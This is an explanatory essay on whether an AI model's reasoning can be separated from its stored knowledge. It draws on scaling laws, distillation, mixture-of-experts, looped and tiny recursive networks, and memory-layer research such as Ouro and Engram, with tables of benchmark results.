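Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says that a large language model has perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain but stores far more knowledge than any one person. He suggests that backpropagation, the method used to train these models, may be better than the brain's method at packing knowledge into a few connections, while the brain's method suits learning as much as possible from a short life, using a huge number of connections.

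The contrast is enormous, even as a rough count of language alone.

| | Connections | Tokens of language | Tokens per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1e14 | 1e9 | 0.00001 |
| GPT-3 | 1.75e11 | 3e11 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8e9 | 1.5e13 | 1,900 |

A person also learns from seeing, touching and doing things, and only part of the brain deals with language. Adjusting for either fact still leaves a large gap.

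Hinton's comparison fits the idea that a big network needs less data, but it can't show that size is the reason, because brains and language models differ in so many other ways. Scaling laws are a better test, since they describe networks that differ only in size and training data. In the formula that OpenAI researchers fitted in 2020, the loss depends on the sum of a parameter term and a data term. With their constants ($N_c$ = 6.4e13, $D_c$ = 1.8e13, $\alpha_N$ = 0.076 and $\alpha_D$ = 0.103), GPT-3's numbers are:

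$(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + D_c/D \approx 78 + 60 = 138$

In an infinitely large network, the size term of 78 would disappear, so the data term could rise to 138 without changing the loss. That would take 1.3e11 tokens. Unlimited size would therefore reduce GPT-3's training text by a little more than half, while a person needs 300 times less. The formula DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla experiments gives almost the same answer, 1.4e11 tokens.

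The same formula implies that an infinitely large network trained on a person's billion tokens would reach about the same loss as a network of 110 million parameters trained on unlimited text. That is roughly the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which wrote fluent sentences, but its text soon lost coherence.

Making a network larger saves more training data when the smaller network was trained for an unusually long time. By DeepMind's formula, an infinitely large network could match Llama 3 8B with about 270 billion tokens, 1/55 of the number Meta used. That is still 270 times as many as a person hears.

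Cannell argued that it matters fairly little how a learner divides a fixed amount of computation between a bigger network and more data. The formulas support this over a moderate range, but not at a billion tokens, where extra parameters hardly help. If brains learn more from less data, most of the advantage must come from something other than extra parameters, such as a better learning method, a good starting point from evolution, or the ability to choose what to look at and try.

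This test is limited because its formulas measure how well a network predicts text, and people may be worse at that than GPT-3, even though they are better at much else. The formulas also come from transformers that trained on each piece of text about once, and this calculation extrapolates them far beyond the sizes anyone had tested. They are good evidence against the claim that a transformer as big as a brain would learn like one, but they don't rule out that some other kind of network makes better use of the extra parameters.

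### Shrinking a network after it has learned

Byrnes thinks his picture explains why developers often get a better small model by training a large one and shrinking it than by training a small one from the start. One way to shrink a model is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2019, has 40% fewer parameters than its teacher, Google's BERT, and kept about 97% of its performance on a standard set of language tests. On Byrnes's account, the teacher needed room for its weak hypotheses, but the student has to store only those that turned out to be right.

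Distillation also has the simpler advantage that the student learns more from each example. Ordinary text shows it one correct next word, while a teacher can supply a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Readers of Sturb and LawrenceC's post discussed this richer feedback, and one also expected that a small model trained on text for long enough would memorise about as much as a distilled one, since it has no more room. If better feedback is the main reason distillation works, a small network might have learned well from the start with the right training, and the teacher's size matters less than Byrnes supposes.

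Either way, distillation shows that a network can perform a skill with fewer parameters than its developers used to discover it, but not how far a network can be shrunk. A 40% cut is far smaller than the reduction from the brain's capacity of at least 58 terabytes to 10 gigabytes. Distillation may save almost nothing on obscure facts, because the smaller network can't store more than its parameters allow. Li's comparison covers years in which distillation was common, yet small models did not measurably improve on his questions.

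A distilled student network may also lack the spare capacity that let its teacher learn quickly. That doesn't matter for a system that only uses what it already knows. But a system that spends months learning a new job might have to do so in the large network and then be distilled again. Owners of small computers could then run the finished model but would depend on someone with much more memory to train it.

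## Whether reasoning can be separated from stored knowledge

A small computer could run a human-level system if the part that reasons were small and could look up most facts elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, thinks developers are racing to build such a part, which he calls a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing it as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

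If reasoning can be separated from stored knowledge, a machine needs only a few gigabytes of fast memory and can keep its facts on disk, so processing speed becomes the main requirement. Otherwise, the machine has to keep a large store of knowledge in fast memory, and memory remains the main requirement.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke illustrates the appeal of separating reasoning from stored knowledge with a model that runs constantly on a phone, summarising messages and researching topics. When an email mentions something unfamiliar, the model can search for it and read a short summary. He thinks this is several orders of magnitude cheaper than using a model big enough to know the facts already. The main objection, in his view, is that reasoning may require a lot of background knowledge.

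Karpathy attributes the much larger size of existing models to how they are trained. In a 2024 post on X, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he compares their training to a closed-book exam on reciting arbitrary passages of the internet. Examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in that text, so a model that learns from it has to absorb both. He expects models to grow before they shrink, because developers need large models to rewrite the text into better training material for small ones. In this account, the entanglement comes from the training text, and reasoning itself may need little knowledge.

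### More parameters, same computation

Mixture-of-experts models offer a way to test whether reasoning can be separated from stored knowledge, because adding experts gives a model more room for knowledge without increasing the computation per token. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared these models with dense models on two invented tasks.

The first task was to memorise a phone book of made-up five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The researchers trained networks on books of 100,000 to 3 million entries and recorded the largest one each network could recall with over 90% accuracy. The size of that book depended on the network's total parameters, regardless of how many were active. A network with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense one with ten times as many.

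The other task was to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. The models trained on a million examples and then had to solve new ones. Here, extra experts helped little, and accuracy depended mostly on the number of active parameters.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved a result that may explain the difference. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is called the transformer's width. To tell whether two points are connected through a third, a one-layer transformer has to pass information about many possible connections through one such list. Adding experts doesn't make the list longer, but a dense network with the same total parameters as one with 64 experts can be about eight times as wide, so it can solve problems that the network with experts can't. The proof covers only a single layer, and a deeper network, or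 one that writes out its steps, might get around the limit.

Memorising is different because each expert can store its own share of the facts. To memorise n arbitrary yes-or-no labels, a dense network needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to n. A mixture-of-experts network of width m can do it with about √(nm) active parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 million labels and a width of 100, that is about 100,000 active parameters.

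The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Scores on factual questions rose with the total number of parameters. On mathematics and common sense, mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models with the same total. Their scores also fell more between mathematics problems from the training data and new ones, which suggests that they had memorised more of the answers.

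These experiments are good evidence that a model can gain factual knowledge without getting much better at reasoning, but they don't establish that reasoning needs few parameters. The dense models did more arithmetic for each token because they had more active parameters, and they were wider. Either difference could explain their advantage. The models were also small by current standards.

### The best size for facts and for code

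When training compute is fixed, as in DeepMind's comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla, a bigger model has to train on less text. If recalling facts depends mainly on storage, the best model for factual questions should be bigger than the best model for reasoning.

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this with nine training budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They used programming to represent reasoning, because reasoning is hard to define. As expected, factual questions favoured bigger models trained on less text, while programming favoured smaller models trained on more text.

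The training material could have caused this, since 58% of it was rich in facts and 20% was code. So the researchers repeated the smallest experiments, varying the share of fact-rich material from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to over 80%. The best model size for each kind of material grew with its share. But when facts and code had the same share, the best model for facts was still bigger. The researchers think this is because code is easier to compress.

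The difference was too small, on its own, to support the idea of a cognitive core. Choosing a different set of test material changed the best model size by more than 30% at the smallest training budget and by more than 10% at the three largest, whereas a core of a few billion parameters would be hundreds of times smaller than the largest models. Roberts and colleagues also looked for the best model size for a given training budget, which may be much larger than the smallest model that could learn to program. And programming itself takes a lot of knowledge, such as which functions a language provides.

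### More computation, same parameters

Developers can also increase a model's computation without adding storage by running the same layers several times. Each pass refines the results of the previous one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, built two such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Both normally run their layers four times for each token.

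To test whether looping adds storage, the researchers trained networks of 1 to 40 million parameters on made-up biographies of up to 500,000 people, similar to the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used. The networks stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops.

Looping made a much bigger difference in an arithmetic task. The networks had to work out nested sums and products and give only the remainder after division by 23, without writing intermediate steps. The addition and multiplication tables for this have 1,058 entries of about 4.5 bits each, or about 600 bytes in total, so they are easy to store. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for expressions of three lengths.

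| Network | Layers run in total | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 2 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, run six times | 12 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, run once | 3 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, run four times | 12 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 12 layers, run once | 12 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

On the longest expressions, a looped network that ran three layers four times did far better than an ordinary network with twelve separate layers, which has four times as many parameters and does the same amount of computation. The researchers suggest that a looped network has to learn a repeated procedure only once, while an ordinary network has to learn it separately in several layers. The twelve-layer network might catch up with more training.

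Looped networks also needed fewer examples to learn to combine facts, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?", possibly because each pass can join two chains of facts formed in earlier passes. The chains would then double in length with each pass, so a chain of eight links would take about three passes. Zhu and colleagues proved that a simplified looped transformer can do this, but did not prove that Ouro does.

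*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which a four-layer model ran its layers up to twelve times. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the total number of layers run, whether the extra layers were new or repeated. Going from 24 layers to 48 therefore adds only as much accuracy as going from four to eight. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, repeating layers improved accuracy 1.19 times as much as adding new ones.

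Results from the full-sized Ouro models suggest that this also works on ordinary text. The table compares the smaller one with two dense models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series.

| Test, % correct | Ouro, 1.4 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.4 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 71.0 | 53.5 | 71.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
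| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 25.8 | 59.6 |

Ouro matches or beats a model nearly three times its size on reasoning and mathematics, but falls behind on the test that depends most on knowledge. This comparison is less reliable evidence than the arithmetic task because the models were trained on different text. The last stage of Ouro's training included many questions with worked answers, which may explain part of its lead in mathematics.

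Looping saves memory capacity but requires more arithmetic. At two FLOP per parameter per pass, the smaller Ouro uses about 1.1e10 FLOP for each token, while the 4-billion-parameter model uses 8e9. Looping probably doesn't save memory bandwidth, since a graphics card can't keep the whole model on its processor chip and has to read the layers from memory again for every pass.

Looping also helps only up to a point. The smaller Ouro scored 41% on the exam questions after one pass, 67% after four, and 64% after eight, so running it longer is not a reliable way to answer harder questions. The rise between one pass and four suggests that using stored knowledge takes computation, although a model trained to make four passes may just do badly when it stops after one.

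### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) took looping much further with the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of only two layers and 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a test that requires working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. It scored 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Most language models at the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse, although the network had less than 0.01% of their parameters.

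*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes how the network keeps two sets of working numbers. It updates the first set several times, using the puzzle and the second set, then uses the result to update the second set. It repeats this cycle several times. An earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used a separate network for each set. It had 27 million parameters and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, so sharing one network improved the score and saved memory.

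Yudkowsky thought a 286 chip might be enough for a human-level intelligence, and at one byte each, the network's 7 million parameters would fit in the 16 megabytes that chip can address. But the network only learns to solve grid puzzles and can't read a question about anything else. The earlier system trained on only about 1,000 examples per task, which works when every problem has the same form. A person who solves the same puzzles can also explain the rule, notice that it resembles a knitting pattern and teach it to a child.

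Later large models have overtaken the tiny network, scoring far above 45% on ARC-AGI-1. This weakens the suggestion that large models lack something that a tiny network has. But 7 megabytes is still enough for some problems that look as if they need general intelligence, much as a network smaller than an insect's brain is enough for chess.

### Keeping knowledge outside the main network

Keeping a model small requires storing its facts elsewhere. The most common way to supply them is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. The knowledge stays on disk as ordinary text, but the model has to process every added passage before it can answer.

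Memory layers instead store the knowledge as parameters in large tables inside the model, which looks up only a few entries for each token. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Berges and colleagues in which such layers improved scores on factual tests. The system that Pouransari and colleagues developed at Apple looks up a block of parameters once per question instead of once per token.

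The researchers sorted 3.2 billion documents into 16 groups by topic, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until they had four levels. Each group had its own block of parameters, which changed only when the model trained on documents from that group. When a question arrives, software finds the closest groups and adds their blocks to the main network. The main network can be small because it doesn't have to store every rare fact.

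The researchers tested three main networks. Each fetched parameters equal to about 10% of its own size from a memory bank of 4.6 to 21 billion parameters. As a control, they also gave each network a general-purpose block of the same size that did not change between questions.

| Main network | Tests | General-purpose block | Fetched block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | Specific knowledge | 35.7% | 40.3% |
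| 160 million | Common knowledge | 47.9% | 48.7% |
| 410 million | Specific knowledge | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 410 million | Common knowledge | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| 1.4 billion | Specific knowledge | 51.3% | 54.9% |
| 1.4 billion | Common knowledge | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Fetching the right block hardly helped on the common-knowledge tests, which include answering questions about a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to. But it added about four points on tests of specific facts, and the effect was much bigger for obscure facts. For the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in the training text, the largest network's accuracy rose from 17% to 83%. When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the 410-million-parameter network's memory bank, its accuracy on all the elements fell from 70% to 20%. We would expect these results if knowledge and other abilities could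 be stored separately.

The bank also seemed to help with more than facts. A 410-million-parameter network trained without a bank on the same amount of text scored 53.2% on the common-knowledge tests. The one trained with a bank scored 55.5%, even when it could use only the general-purpose block. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that moving rare facts into the bank leaves the main network freer to learn other things. Some of the gain may come from the block's 50 million additional parameters.

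The researchers also compared fetching parameters with retrieving text passages. Without help, the 1.4-billion-parameter network scored 46.9% on specific knowledge. Passages from the 70-terabyte training collection lowered this to 46.1%, passages from Wikipedia raised it to 49.2%, and fetched parameters raised it to 52.4%. The test put retrieval at some disadvantage, because the networks had not been trained to use the passages. Combining the two methods worked best for the 410-million-parameter network, the only size for which the researchers report that result.

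The results are encouraging for Byrnes's plan to keep dormant knowledge off the graphics card. With the bank in ordinary main memory, fetching a block took 23 milliseconds, and writing 40 tokens took 1,070 milliseconds instead of 1,017. But the software chooses the block from the wording of the question, and a hard problem may turn out halfway through to involve a different subject. The system would then have to detect this and fetch another block.

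### When more memory improves reasoning

Separating the two would be simple if a store of facts improved only factual answers. A system called Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, did more than that. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added it to a mixture-of-experts model as follows:

1. As the model reads, Engram takes the last two or three tokens, such as the end of a name or common phrase.
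2. A fixed formula turns them into row numbers in a huge table.
3. The model reads the numbers stored in those rows, which it learned during training.
4. A small component compares them with the rest of the text and largely ignores them if they don't fit.

The researchers removed 17 of the 72 experts from which the model selects to process each token, and used their parameters for the table instead. The original and modified models each had 26.7 billion total parameters and 3.8 billion active ones, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had a table about three times as large but did the same amount of computation per token.

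| Test, % correct | No table | With table | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

Adding the table raised the model's scores by 5 points on reasoning puzzles and by only 1.9 on trivia questions. This counts against a clean separation between reasoning and stored knowledge, because a simple look-up store made the model better at reasoning.

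Cheng and colleagues argue that the table saves the model from working out familiar phrases. When an ordinary model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", its first layers represent only the country, then a royal title, and the model needs about six layers to identify the person. With the table, the model can get this information in one step and use the remaining layers for something else. Measurements of the models' internal activity support this explanation. The fifth layer of the model with a table was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model without one.

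If this is right, memory helped reasoning by replacing computation, which fits Lenat and Feigenbaum's description of knowledge as the saved results of past searches. But memory can replace only some of the computation. In smaller experiments, the model did best when the table had 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. Giving the table most of these parameters made the model worse, because too few experts were left to process what it looked up. Tripling the table in the full-sized model improved results on the puzzles but not on mathematics or programming, though the researchers think the model with the larger table needed more training.

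They also switched the table off in the finished model. It kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 93% on C3, a reading test where the passage contains the information needed to answer. This suggests that the model relied heavily on the table to recall facts but mostly on its other parts to read. The researchers concentrated on factual questions and reading because removing part of a trained model disrupts it, which makes results on mixed tasks hard to interpret. So we can't tell from this test how much the reasoning puzzles depended on the table.

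Even a table that improves reasoning can be stored outside fast memory. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so software can fetch the rows from main memory while the model is still computing an earlier layer. A mixture-of-experts model can't do this, because its router selects each layer's experts only when the computation reaches that layer. In a speed test, keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in main memory slowed the model by less than 3%. At two bytes per parameter, the table takes up 200 gigabytes. That is more memory than most home computers have, but it is far cheaper than the same amount on graphics cards.

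### Removing memorised text

Another approach is to remove what a trained model has memorised. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) compares several ways to do this by editing the model's parameters. One uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the model's errors increase when its parameters change.

The examples include passages that the original model could recite. Given the words "if you had a window into the history of", the original model continued with a stock phrase about historical records. After the curvature edit, it wrote a different but sensible question. Another editing method left the model repeating the word "measure" on some other prompts.

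This suggests that a model can lose exact wording without losing fluency, if the edit is careful enough. But continuing a sentence sensibly takes much less reasoning than solving a problem. A cognitive core would have to still be able to solve problems after losing far more than a few memorised passages.

### How small reasoning models do now

Of existing models, small ones trained to reason at length before answering come closest to a cognitive core. Zhu and colleagues tested several on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

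| Model | AIME 2024, % correct | GPQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 61.3 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 73.0 | 59.1 |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 65.0 | 45.5 |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | 64.7 | 52.7 |

The smaller Ouro model, which takes up 1.4 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, can solve most of the problems in a competition that few people could do well in. It beats the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 at mathematics but scores nine points lower on science, where a model can't work out everything from the question. This fits the idea that small models can reason well but don't know enough.

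Other results don't fit as neatly. On SuperGPQA, which covers about 285 graduate subjects, the larger Ouro scored 53.7% and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 48.0%. Within the Qwen3 series, larger models also did much better at mathematics. Because these models are dense, the larger ones both store more and do more arithmetic, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two mattered.

Li found that newer open models reason better than older ones of the same size but recall no more obscure facts. This is better evidence that reasoning and recall can improve separately, because better training evidently improved reasoning without more parameters. But the comparison of recall covers only obscure facts, and the newer models may also have learned more methods for solving problems.

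### Whether skill is itself stored knowledge

Learned methods are the strongest reason to doubt that a reasoning core could work with little stored knowledge. A doctor can look up the treatment for a rare disease but first has to suspect that the patient has it. A programmer who has fixed thousands of bugs has learned which explanations to try first. Most of what looked like reasoning in Dendral came from its rules for interpreting measurements, which were also knowledge. On this view, getting better at reasoning largely means storing more methods, examples and associations. Byrnes instead attributes most of this ability to the way people learn.

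A core of the size Karpathy describes would have room for a lot of such knowledge. At two bits per parameter, 3 billion parameters can store 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is six times Landauer's estimate of everything an adult remembers. If a person's skills consisted of 100,000 learned methods of one kilobyte each (both invented figures), the methods would fill only 100 megabytes. So even if skill is mostly stored knowledge, it may fit in a small model. A small model would not be enough if skills take up far more space than memory tests detect, or if learning them requires a much larger model.

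Running such a core would still use a larger share of a graphics card's memory bandwidth than of its arithmetic capacity. At one byte per parameter, the larger Ouro model takes up 2.6 gigabytes. Writing 50 tokens per second with four passes each takes about 1e12 FLOP/s, roughly 1% of what a 4090 can do. It also requires reading about 520 gigabytes per second, half of the card's bandwidth. The cheapest parts of a gaming computer could hold the knowledge that the core doesn't store.

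External text works well for separate facts, such as telephone numbers, but less well for a whole subject that a model has to reason about. Someone who has never studied chemistry can't do a chemist's job just by consulting a textbook, because each page depends on ideas from earlier ones. A model could read the whole book first, but at the rate given earlier for Llama, a textbook of 500,000 tokens would take up 165 gigabytes of attention cache. The same material might take up a few megabytes if stored as parameters, so keeping a subject in external text could require far more fast memory than it saves.
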